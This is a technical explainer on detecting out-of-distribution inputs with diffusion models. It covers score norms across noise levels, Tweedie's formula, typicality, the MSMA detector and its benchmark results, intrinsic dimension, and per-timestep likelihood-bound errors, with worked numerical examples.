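# Detecting unfamiliar inputs with diffusion models: score norms and other statistics across noise levels

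## What a diffusion model computes, and how a novelty score is tested

Novelty detection, which most papers call out-of-distribution detection, is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a given collection of data. It matters because a neural network returns an answer, often a confident one, for any input of the right shape, whether or not its training data contained anything similar. A classifier of animal photographs will label a picture of a house number as an animal, and a novelty detector can reject that picture before it reaches the classifier. Other applications aim to find the unusual inputs themselves. For example, in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) wanted to find atypical early brain development in medical scans.

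A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. People mostly use it to generate images, by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. It can also detect unfamiliar inputs, because removing noise well depends on which images are common and which are rare, and the network's output estimates how the probability density of the data changes around the input. A detector uses such outputs to compute a novelty score, a single number that is high for unfamiliar inputs and low for familiar ones.

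### Noise, the noise prediction and the score

Training starts by damaging images on purpose. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method its standard form: they scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1 and mix in Gaussian noise over 1,000 timesteps. There is no need to go through the steps in order, since the noised image at any timestep t has a closed form:

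x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε, with σ_t² = 1 − ᾱ_t

Here x_0 is the clean image and ε is an array of independent standard normal values, one for each value in the image. The factor ᾱ_t is the product of 1 − β_s over all steps s up to t, where β_s rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. At t = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a little more than one step on the 256-level grey scale. At t = 300 the image is scaled to about 63% of its original amplitude and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.78. At t = 1,000 less than 1% of the original amplitude is left.

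Each training step draws an image, a timestep and some noise, and computes x_t. The network takes x_t and t as input and outputs a guess at ε, the noise prediction ε_θ(x_t, t). Gradient descent then reduces the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

averaged over images, timesteps and noise. Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a lower bound on the log likelihood of the data, a sum with one term per timestep. They dropped the weights that the bound puts on its terms, which shifts the training effort away from very small amounts of noise, and found that the generated images improved.

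No network can recover ε exactly, because many combinations of a clean image and a noise array produce the same x_t. The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of ε over all those combinations, each weighted by its probability. That average has a second meaning. Write p_t for the density of noised images at timestep t. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_t(x_t): an array of the same size as the image, pointing in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. The two quantities differ only by a factor:

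ε_θ(x_t, t) ≈ −σ_t · ∇ log p_t(x_t)

To see why, suppose that the clean image x_0 is known. Then x_t is Gaussian around √ᾱ_t · x_0, and the gradient of its log density is −(x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_0)/σ_t², which equals −ε/σ_t. Averaged over all the clean images that could have produced x_t, the gradient becomes the score of p_t, and −ε/σ_t becomes the average noise divided by −σ_t. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to a 2011 result by Pascal Vincent. The argument matters in practice because it lets a model learn the score without computing p_t, which is intractable for images.

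The score also gives the best guess at the clean image. This is Tweedie's formula:

√ᾱ_t · E[x_0 | x_t] = x_t + σ_t² · ∇ log p_t(x_t)

The expectation on the left is the mean of all clean images compatible with x_t. Lai and colleagues describe this denoised estimate as the result of taking one uphill step of size σ_t² from x_t on the log density of the noised data, up to the scaling by √ᾱ_t. *GEPC* (2026), a paper on novelty detection, derives the formula by first dividing x_t by √ᾱ_t. This gives the clean image plus noise of standard deviation σ_t/√ᾱ_t, which is the additive case that the classical formula covers.

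We can check this with a single pixel whose clean value follows a standard normal distribution, using √ᾱ_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6. The noised pixel then has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the score at x_t is −x_t. Suppose the noised pixel is 1. The score is −1, the noise prediction is 0.6, and the best guess at the clean pixel is (1 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.8. The clean pixel might have been 1.25 with no noise, or 0.5 with a noise value of 1, and 0.8 is the average over all such possibilities. For real images, this average is sharp at low noise because few clean images fit the noised one. At high noise, very different images fit equally well, so the average is a blur near the mean of the training data.

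### Familiar inputs are typical, not extreme

In high dimensions, the input with the highest density can be unlike nearly all samples, so it need not be the most familiar. Suppose the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour image are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every number is zero, which is a uniformly grey image. But the squared length of a sample is a sum of 3,072 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78. The length therefore stays close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Fewer than one sample in a trillion is shorter than 50, even though the density at the grey image is about 10^667 times the density at length 55.4.

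Samples lie in a thin shell because the amount of space at distance r from the centre grows as r^3,071 while the density falls as e^(−r²/2). The product of the two has a narrow peak at r ≈ 55.4.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built a detector on this observation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They call an input typical if its negative log density is close to the distribution's average, and they count inputs whose density is too high or too low as novel. At least one trained image model closely parallels the Gaussian. This model, trained on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, yet nobody had observed it generating one. Choi and colleagues had earlier considered typicality as an explanation for why density misleads in image models, and judged it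 not to be crucial.

In the Gaussian example the score at x is −x, so its length is about 55.4 for nearly every sample and exactly 0 for the grey image. A detector that used a short score as a sign of familiarity would therefore rank the grey image as the most familiar input. Familiar inputs have scores of about the usual length, so a score that is much shorter or much longer suggests an unfamiliar input.

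An unfamiliar input can still have a typical value, though. An array with one entry of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros has a typical length, density and score length, but the Gaussian would never produce it. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their own test can also miss outliers from a distribution whose typical region lies inside the model's. Any one statistic discards most of the information in an image, so the choice of statistic strongly affects which unfamiliar inputs a detector can catch.

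### The test protocol

The designer of a detector has a set of unlabelled familiar images, called the inlier set, but no examples of the inputs the detector must reject. The designer usually runs the diffusion model on the inliers, computes some statistic for each, and fits a simple density estimate, called the calibration model, to the resulting values. For a new input, the detector computes the same statistic and uses the calibration model to estimate how common that value is among inliers.

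For a statistic that is a single number, the standard choice is a kernel density estimate. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes the method, which places a small Gaussian bump on each inlier's value, averages the bumps into a smooth curve h, and uses −log h(v) as the novelty score of an input with value v. In the Gaussian example, the curve would be a narrow hump around 55.4. The detector would reject both the grey image, at 0, and an over-contrasted image of length 70, because h is almost zero at those values. When the statistic is a list of several numbers, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of a few multidimensional Gaussians) can estimate the density instead. Mahmood and colleagues also tried a normalising flow (an invertible network with a computable density) and the distance to the nearest inliers.

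The diffusion model itself does not have to be trained on the inlier set. Mahmood and colleagues train a new network for each inlier set, but in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) train one network on a base set and refit only the calibration model when the inliers change, which takes far less compute.

To measure success, researchers take two public data sets, treat one as familiar, and check whether the detector separates it from the other. Five sets recur:

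- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, among them dogs, horses and trucks; Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets aside 10,000 of them for testing.
- CIFAR-100 is its sibling, drawn from the same larger collection, with 50,000 training images in 100 classes according to TIB's *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024).
- SVHN consists of small colour photographs of house numbers.
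- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces.
- Textures consists of photographs of surfaces and patterns, with no particular object in view.

In the notation "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN", the inlier set comes first. The order matters because the detector has access only to the inlier set before the test. Heng and colleagues use CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as inlier sets and pair each with four other datasets, for a total of twelve tests.

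The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) interprets it, with outliers as the class to detect, as the probability that a random outlier gets a higher novelty score than a random inlier. If three inliers have novelty scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two outliers have 3 and 5, the outlier scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. A designer can't simply reverse the scores in that case, because discovering that they need reversing requires outliers. The AUROC requires no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't account for how rare outliers are in use. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if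 one input in ten thousand is novel.

Some pairs of datasets are much harder to tell apart than others. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are a far pair. Their images differ in subject, but also in colour, background and amount of detail, so a detector can separate them without responding to the subject. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a near pair, because their images share a format and style and differ mainly in subject. In the comparison by Heng and colleagues, the highest AUROC for a diffusion-based detector was 0.992 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.615 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Averaging across pairs hides this gap. If one of twelve tests uses a near pair, raising its AUROC from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the average by only 0.025.

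Detectors also differ in how much computation they need, which can be compared by counting model calls, or evaluations of the network. Heng and colleagues count 10 calls per image for their own detector and for that of Mahmood and colleagues, and 1,000 for the likelihood bound. Two methods that corrupt an image, repair it with the model and measure the difference need 350 and 10,000 calls. Some statistics also require derivatives of the network. Barkley and colleagues list these separately as Jacobian–vector products, each of which gives the rate at which the network's output changes as the input moves in a chosen direction. They treat one product as requiring about as much computation as an ordinary call, so their two-level detector, which uses two ordinary calls and two products, needs the equivalent of four calls. The count is only a rough guide to running time, because calls at separate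 noise levels can run in parallel, while calls along a path from image to noise must run one after another.

### Why the likelihood alone is not enough

Generative models often give simple unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, so low likelihood, the obvious novelty score, can fail to flag them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow model on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned 3.464 bits per dimension to CIFAR-10 test images and only 2.389 to SVHN, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that the likelihood of random-noise images rose as they averaged the noise over larger blocks, which made the images simpler. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 on CIFAR-10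 vs SVHN in their tests. Diffusion models have the same weakness, which *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) traces to the low-noise terms of the likelihood bound. Testing for typical likelihoods instead of high ones partly fixes this. Heng and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.870 for such a test on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, but only 0.548 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

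## The size of the score at one noise level and across many

The density itself is often too high for simple unfamiliar images, but its gradient may still give them away. Mahmood and colleagues built their detector on the length of the score, or score norm, starting from an identity that follows from the chain rule:

‖∇ log p(x)‖ = ‖∇p(x)‖ / p(x)

The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density itself. Unfamiliar inputs should have a low density under the inlier distribution, so one would expect their score norms to be large. This holds for the one-dimensional standard normal distribution, where the score norm at x is |x|. From x = 1 to x = 5, the norm rises from 1 to 5 while the density falls by a factor of about 160,000.

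The argument fails where the numerator, the gradient of the density, is also close to zero, as in a flat region or at the top of a small local mode. The score is short there however low the density is. Mahmood and colleagues found signs of this in a network they trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. At the lowest noise level, CIFAR-10 images had long scores, as the argument predicts, but the handwritten digits of MNIST had scores about as long as those of the clothing images. Combining the norms from ten noise levels separated the digits from the clothing better than the lowest level alone.

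### Why each outlier needs its own noise level

Adding Gaussian noise to the data smooths their density. The new density at a point is a weighted average of the old density around it, and more noise widens the area being averaged. Mahmood and colleagues illustrated this with a one-dimensional mixture that has inliers near 10 and outliers both in a sparse region around 30 and at a small local mode near 50. They compared three noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.1, 10 and 20.

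We can put numbers on this by giving 99% of the probability to a Gaussian centred at 10 and 1% to a Gaussian centred at 50, each with standard deviation 5. Noise of standard deviation σ raises both variances to v = 25 + σ². The score at x is then (m − x)/v, where m is the average of the two centres, weighted by how likely each Gaussian is to have produced x. The score norms are:

| Input | σ = 0.1 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 |
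|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inlier at 15 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Outlier at 30 | 0.784 | 0.157 | 0.046 |
| Outlier at 50 | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.088 |

The outlier at 30 has about four times the norm of the ordinary inlier at every level. The outlier at 50 is harder to detect. With almost no noise, it sits at the peak of its own small mode, where the gradient vanishes. At σ = 10, the large mode has a weight of only 14% in the average m, and the outlier's norm is nearly the same as the inlier's. At σ = 20, that weight rises to 94%, and the outlier's norm is more than seven times the inlier's.

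The highest noise level would be enough by itself in this example, but not in general. Mahmood and colleagues found that at σ = 20 the norms of their inliers overlapped with those of the points around 30, so outliers between 10 and 30 would be hard to detect. High noise can also fill in gaps between groups of inliers. Suppose the familiar data form two round clusters in the plane, centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0) with standard deviation 1, and an outlier lies at (0, 5). With noise of 0.1, the outlier's norm is 4.95, while an inlier one standard deviation from its centre has a norm of about 1. Noise of 10 merges the clusters into one broad peak centred at (0, 0). The outlier is about as far from this centre as the inliers are, and its norm of 0.050 is close to the 0.045 of an inlier at (6, 0).

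### The distance to the denoised input

Mahmood and colleagues add noise without shrinking the image, so a noised input is x̃ = x + σε. In this notation, Tweedie's formula says that the denoised version of x̃ is x̃ + σ² · s(x̃), where s is the score at noise level σ. It follows that

σ² · ‖s(x̃)‖ = distance between x̃ and its denoised version

The score norm therefore measures how far the denoiser moves its input. This differs from the denoising error, which is the distance from the denoised version to the clean original. Many detectors use the denoising error as their novelty score, on the assumption that a model removes noise best from the kind of image it was trained on.

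Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove in *DUO* that the assumption that outliers have larger denoising errors can fail even for a perfect denoiser. They write the average squared error on outliers, minus the average on inliers, as a sum of two terms. The first is never negative and grows with the difference between the scores of the noised inlier and noised outlier distributions. The second compares outliers with inliers on how much uncertainty about the clean image remains once the noised image is known. It is negative when outliers are easier to denoise, and if it outweighs the first term, outliers have the lower average error.

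Suppose the familiar data are the two numbers −1 and 1, the outlier is 0, and the noise has standard deviation 2. The best denoiser maps a noisy input x̃ to tanh(x̃/4), which is usually close to 0 because the noise makes it hard to tell which number was the original. Its average squared error is therefore lower for the outlier (about 0.17) than for the familiar data (about 0.80).

The score norm has the same weakness if only inputs with large norms count as novel. Without added noise, the denoiser leaves the outlier at 0, so its score norm is zero, while both inliers have a norm of 0.19. A calibration model corrects this because no inlier has a norm near zero.

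### The norm and intrinsic dimension

At low noise levels, the score norm of a noised image depends mostly on how complex the image is. An image with D pixel values is a point in D-dimensional space, but realistic images fill very little of that space. Researchers often idealise them as lying on a surface of much lower dimension d, the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways an image can vary and still be realistic.

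Suppose that the noise is small enough for the surface to look flat and for the density along it to look constant. The noise array ε then splits into two parts:

- D − d components point away from the surface. Clean images have no spread in these directions, so any displacement must be noise, and an ideal network predicts these components exactly.
- d components point along the surface. A displaced image looks just like another clean image, so x̃ reveals nothing about these components, and the best prediction is their average, zero.

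The noise prediction therefore consists of D − d independent standard normal values and d zeros. Its squared length averages D − d. Since the noise prediction is −σ times the score,

σ² · E‖s(x̃)‖² ≈ D − d

*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for the training loss. Under the same two conditions, the lowest possible average of ‖ε − ε_θ‖² is d, because each direction along the surface contributes an error of 1 and each direction away from it contributes 0. This minimum and the average of ‖ε_θ‖² for the best predictor add up to D, the average squared length of the noise.

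For a 32 × 32 colour image, D is 3,072. If the image lies on a 100-dimensional surface, σ‖s‖ is about √2,972 ≈ 54.5. For a more complex image on a 1,000-dimensional surface, the score is shorter, and σ‖s‖ is about √2,072 ≈ 45.5. Random noise gives each value a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so a single noised copy is enough to tell the two images apart.

Real data scatter slightly around a surface. Yeats and colleagues model this scatter as Gaussian, with standard deviation τ in each direction away from the surface. Each such direction then contributes σ²/(σ² + τ²) to the average of σ²‖s‖², instead of the 1 it would contribute if the surface were perfectly thin. The average is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data vary by less than the noise. More directions meet this condition as the noise increases, so the apparent dimension of the data falls. Yeats and colleagues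 observed this with Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator that works on compressed images of 16,384 numbers. At low noise its images seemed to occupy most of those dimensions, and at high noise they looked like a single point.

Several methods use diffusion models to estimate d for its own sake. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced one that makes many slightly noisy copies of an image, computes the score of each and stacks the scores into a matrix. At low noise the scores point straight back towards the surface, so the number of large singular values of the matrix estimates D − d. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) applies this method to robot arms, where d is known to be the number of joints minus the number of constraints on the arm's position.

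The matrix method is expensive for images, since its inventors propose using four times as many scores as there are dimensions. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, derived a cheaper estimator called FLIPD:

d ≈ D + σ² · (tr ∇s + ‖s‖²)

The trace tr ∇s is the sum of the second derivatives of the log density along the coordinate axes. FLIPD scales the image to suit the model but adds no noise. At a clean image on the surface, the norm is close to zero and the trace is −(D − d)/σ², so the formula gives d. At a noised image, the norm term would add D − d, so the formula would give D for every image. Yeats and colleagues instead average the denoising error over eight noise draws, which needs no derivatives. On five synthetic surfaces of known dimension, their estimates were off by 3.2 dimensions on average and FLIPD's by 4.3, in the setting where both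 did best.

Nobody knows the true dimension of a photograph, but the estimates agree with other measures of complexity. Kamkari and colleagues found that FLIPD correlated more strongly with PNG compression than competing estimators did, although its values depended on the network's architecture. Images that compress well have few dimensions, and generative models assign them high likelihoods. The score norm at low noise can therefore flag a house number among CIFAR-10 images simply because the house number is plainer. If the unfamiliar images are as complex as the familiar ones, the norm cannot distinguish them by complexity.

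In principle, the norm also responds to images that lie off the surface. An ideal denoiser would move an image at distance r from the surface back onto it, which adds r²/σ² to σ²‖s‖². With r = 1 and σ = 0.01, this adds 10,000, more than three times the largest possible contribution from complexity in a 32 × 32 image. But trained networks are not ideal away from their training data. Javid and colleagues point out that a learned denoiser adapts to the geometry of its input and may restore unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. It would then move an unfamiliar image less than an ideal denoiser would, so the added term would be smaller.

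### Multiscale score matching analysis

Mahmood and colleagues called their detector multiscale score matching analysis, or MSMA. It works as follows:

1. Train one network on the inlier set at ten noise levels. The levels form a geometric sequence from 1 to 0.01, so each is about 0.6 times the one before: 1, 0.60, 0.36, 0.22 and so on. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, which means that the strongest noise has a standard deviation as large as the whole pixel range.
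2. For each training image, compute the score at all ten levels and take its squared norm, scaled by the noise level so that the ten values have similar sizes. The result is a score-norm profile of ten numbers.
3. Fit a calibration model to the profiles of the training images.
4. Compute the profile of a new image with ten model calls, and use the calibration model to judge how unusual it is.

Mahmood and colleagues tried three calibration models: a Gaussian mixture of 2 to 20 components (the number chosen by cross-validation), a small normalising flow, and the distance to the five nearest training profiles.

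The calibration model can use the pattern across levels as well as the individual norms. In the one-dimensional mixture, the outlier at 50 has the profile (0.000, 0.045, 0.088), which rises with the noise, while the ordinary inlier's profile (0.200, 0.040, 0.012) falls. It would be hard to tell the two inputs apart using only the middle number.

The published procedure gives the network the test image and each noise level without adding noise to the image. In a direction where the familiar images have a Gaussian spread of τ, adding noise would make the contribution to the average squared norm σ²/(σ² + τ²), as above. Without added noise, the contribution is σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²)², which is largest when τ equals σ and close to zero when τ is much smaller or much larger. For familiar images, each number in the profile therefore mostly reflects the directions in which the images vary by about the corresponding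 noise level, and does not estimate D − d. Because no random noise is added, the same image always has the same profile.

### How well MSMA detects unfamiliar images

MSMA clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, the pair on which likelihood had failed so badly. The AUROC depended on the calibration model, and no calibration model was best on every pair:

| Inliers vs outliers | Gaussian mixture | Flow | Nearest neighbours |
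|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.693 |
| Brain scans, age 9–11 vs age 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Brain scans, age 9–11 vs age 6 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.955 still makes many mistakes. When Mahmood and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the Gaussian mixture also accepted 11.4% of the house numbers, and the nearest-neighbour version accepted 4.1%. For comparison, they cite an AUROC of 0.83 for an earlier detector that used a single gradient norm from a different kind of model, without noise levels.

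Nearest neighbours worked best on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and worst on FashionMNIST vs MNIST, so a designer with no outliers to test on could not have known which calibration model to pick. The FashionMNIST result is also the weakest in the table. On that pair, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.089, while a likelihood-ratio method with tuned settings had a reported AUROC of 0.994. Mahmood and colleagues could not reproduce the higher figure with the method's public code.

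The brain scan experiment is closer to a real application. The inliers were scans of children aged 9 to 11, and the outliers were scans of children aged 1, 2, 4 and 6. The older these younger children are, the less their brains differ from the inliers'. The mixture's AUROC fell gradually from 0.999 at age 1 to 0.950 at age 6. The inliers and outliers came from separate studies, so differences in scanning may have made the outliers easier to detect. But all the outliers came from one database, so a constant difference between the studies would not explain the decline with age.

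Mahmood and colleagues also tested 1, 3, 10, 15 and 20 noise levels, using CIFAR-10 as the inlier set and a pool of other photographs as outliers. Performance was close to its best with 10 levels and changed little with more, while 3 were too few. The single-level version used only the strongest noise, so its poor result does not show how well a lower level would have done by itself. On the same data, they tried 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 as the strongest noise level, and 1 worked best.

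In 2024, Heng and colleagues re-ran MSMA from its public code as a baseline for their own detector, DiffPath, which follows an image along its path to noise. MSMA had the highest average AUROC in their comparison, 0.945 over twelve dataset pairs. It scored 0.957 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, close to the original figure, and at least 0.91 on every other pair except CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.615. Without that pair, its average is 0.975.

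Javid and colleagues' 2026 comparison leaves out MSMA, but nine of its twelve dataset pairs also appear in the 2024 comparison. On those nine, MSMA averages 0.928 in the 2024 re-run, and Javid and colleagues' own detector, DUO, averages 0.969 in the 2026 results. DUO combines the denoising error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the same method can perform very differently in the two papers. On SVHN vs CelebA, for example, the two versions of DiffPath in the main 2024 results have AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.979, while the 2026 paper lists 0.328 for DiffPath.

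### Perfect results on LSUN and TinyImageNet

Some of MSMA's original results look too good. With CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, the mixture and the flow both had an AUROC of 1.000 against LSUN (scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens) and TinyImageNet (photographs from 200 ImageNet classes). Both outlier sets had been scaled down to 32 × 32 pixels for an earlier paper. Scaling leaves traces such as blur or jagged edges, and score norms at low noise may well respond to these.

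Scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because MSMA did just as well on versions of the two sets made of unscaled 32 × 32 crops from the original photographs. But these crops also differ from CIFAR-10 images in ways unrelated to their subject. A small crop from a large photograph usually shows part of an object or a patch of background, with less detail than a whole scene shrunk to the same number of pixels.

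A comparison across data sets suggests that MSMA was responding mainly to such differences. The mixture had an AUROC of 1.000 on TinyImageNet and 0.955 on SVHN, and the re-run had 0.615 on CIFAR-100. If score norms reflected the subject of the images, SVHN should have been the easiest of the three to detect, because it shows house numbers, while TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, like CIFAR-10, consist largely of photographs of animals and everyday objects. CIFAR-100 is the only one of the three that comes from the same source as CIFAR-10. The perfect results therefore probably reflect how the images were prepared, including how they were resized. Heng and colleagues later showed that careless resizing can have this effect on their own detector.

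### Estimating how noisy an input looks

*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) introduced diffusion time estimation, which also involves many noise levels. MSMA's network takes an image and a noise level and returns a score, whereas this method's network takes only the image and predicts how much noise it contains. That prediction is the novelty score, so an input that looks noisier counts as more novel. The method needs only one model call and doesn't use a profile.

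The reasoning behind it is that noise moves an image away from the data, so the amount of noise can stand in for distance. Suppose that the data set has a single point, at the origin, and that all noise variances are equally likely beforehand. The probability of a variance σ² given an input x is then proportional to

σ^(−D) · exp(−‖x‖² / 2σ²)

which is an inverse gamma distribution. It peaks at σ² = ‖x‖²/D, the squared distance to the data point divided by the number of dimensions. An input of 3,072 dimensions at a distance of 5.54 looks as if it contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

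With many data points, the probability becomes a sum of such terms, and the nearest points contribute most of it when the noise is low. The paper's non-parametric version, which requires no diffusion model, replaces the squared distance to the origin with the average squared distance to the k nearest training points. The estimated noise then depends only on that average and increases with it, so the method ranks inputs exactly as nearest-neighbour distance does.

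The neural versions learn to predict the noise from artificially noised data, which avoids searching the training set for every new input. The paper tests them on 57 data sets from ADBench, a benchmark that includes tables as well as images and texts converted to feature vectors. When the training data contained only familiar examples, diffusion time estimation outperformed every earlier method except nearest neighbours. It worked better on feature vectors from a pretrained network than on raw images. One possible reason for the weaker results on raw images is that an unfamiliar image need not look noisy. A smooth picture can be far from all the training images, and the exact calculation would reflect that distance. A network that has learned to recognise grain, however, may predict little noise.

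### Patches and categorical data

A single profile describes a whole image, so a doctor cannot use it to tell which part of a scan is unusual. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2024) therefore computes a separate profile for each patch of a three-dimensional brain scan. What is normal for a patch depends on its position and on the rest of the brain, so the calibration model, a normalising flow, also takes the patch's position and a summary of the whole scan as inputs. The method produces a map of how unusual each patch is.

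They used 1,650 scans of typically developing children and added simulated lesions to the test scans. The method found 83% of the lesions, and 96% of the regions it marked were lesions. It outperformed methods that reconstruct a healthy version of the scan and look for differences. Simulated lesions are a limited test, though, since real ones vary more in shape and contrast.

The score can't be computed directly for a categorical variable such as occupation, because the variable has no gradient. *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2023) therefore replaces each category with a list of probabilities, one per possible value, which can change smoothly. The method adds random values from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of these probabilities, divides by a number called the temperature and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.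 A high temperature makes all values nearly equally likely, so it corresponds to a high noise level. The remaining steps are the same as in MSMA, with 20 temperatures between 2 and 20 and a Gaussian mixture as the calibration model.

This method performed consistently well on seven tabular data sets, six of them purely categorical. Mahmood and colleagues also applied it to image segmentation, where a model assigns a category to every pixel. They trained it on correct segmentations and used it to score the output of another model. The method's novelty scores correlated strongly with the segmentation errors, and the segmentations it ranked as most unusual contained clear failures.

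## The terms of the likelihood bound, timestep by timestep

To compute a score norm, a detector needs only the network's output. The likelihood bound compares that output with the noise that the detector actually mixed into the image, and it does so at every timestep. For an image x_0, the full bound is

−log p(x_0) ≤ E[L_T + Σ L_{t−1} + L_0]

where E averages over the random noise and the sum runs from t = 2 to t = T. The right-hand side is an upper limit on the negative log likelihood, so a small total suggests a high likelihood. It has three parts:

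- L_T compares the fully noised image with pure Gaussian noise and doesn't involve the network. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, it is at most 0.06 for a 32 × 32 colour image, while the total usually runs to thousands, so a detector can ignore it.
- L_{t−1} compares two distributions over the slightly less noisy image x_{t−1}. One describes what x_{t−1} could be, given both x_t and the clean image, and the other is the network's guess from x_t alone. The term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero only if they are identical.
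- L_0 is the negative log probability that the network gives to the exact clean pixel values after seeing x_1, the image with the least noise.

Both distributions in a middle term are Gaussian. Their means differ only because one uses the actual noise ε where the other uses the prediction ε_θ, so the divergence reduces to a squared error. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, write it as

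E[L_{t−1}] = K_t · E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + C_t

The constant C_t is the same for every image. If the network's guess has a fixed variance of β_t, one of the two choices that Ho and colleagues tried, the weight is

K_t = β_t / (2 · (1 − β_t) · σ_t²)

This weight is 0.273 at t = 2, 0.074 at t = 10, 0.010 at t = 100 and 0.005 at t = 300, then rises again to 0.010 at t = 1,000. An error at t = 2 therefore counts about 54 times as much as an equally large error at t = 300. The usual training loss weights the two errors equally. A network trained with that loss can still be used to compute the true bound, because a detector can apply the weights when it adds up the errors. But some papers use the name of the bound, often shortened to ELBO, for sums with quite different weights.

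### The error and the norm are different statistics

The error ‖ε − ε_θ‖² differs from the norm ‖ε_θ‖ that MSMA uses, though the two are easy to confuse. In the earlier single-pixel example, a noised value of 1 could come from a noise value of 1 or 0. The prediction is 0.6 in both cases, so the squared norm is 0.36 in both. The squared error is 0.16 when the noise was 1 and 0.36 when it was 0. At low noise, a higher intrinsic dimension raises the error but lowers the norm.

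The error also measures how far the denoised image x̂_0 is from the clean one:

‖ε − ε_θ‖² = (ᾱ_t / σ_t²) · ‖x_0 − x̂_0‖²

The factor in front is about 530 at t = 10, 0.66 at t = 300 and 0.00004 at t = 1,000. At the highest noise levels, x_t is almost entirely noise, so the network can predict the noise nearly perfectly with very little information about the image.

### Why plain images have low errors

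Noise is easier to identify on a plain surface than on a detailed one. Suppose a network can detect that an 8 × 8 patch of a grey image is flat but has no information about its brightness. It can estimate the brightness by averaging the 64 noisy pixels and attribute every deviation from that average to noise. It misses only the average of the noise over the patch, which adds 1 to the expected squared error. If the patch instead has a fine texture, with pixels that vary independently and by much more than the noise, the network can't separate texture from noise. Its best prediction of the noise is then zero everywhere, and the expected squared error is 64.

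A 32 × 32 grey image has 16 such patches. A photograph with eight flat and eight textured patches would have an error of about 520, and a house number with fourteen flat and two textured patches would have an error of about 142. The network can reach this lower error without having seen a house number, because ordinary photographs contain enough sky and wall for it to learn about flat patches.

More noise reduces this advantage. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the texture, a textured patch contributes 6.4 instead of 64, and the two images have errors of about 59 and 27. The error then depends more on coarse features such as overall shape, which the network may predict better for familiar images.

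Goodier and Campbell measured the average loss at each timestep in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They trained a separate network on each inlier set, with 1,000 timesteps:

| Inliers vs outliers | Which images had the higher average loss |
|---|---|
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Outliers |
| MNIST vs FashionMNIST | Outliers |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | Inliers at low noise, outliers at higher noise |
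| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Inliers at all noise levels |

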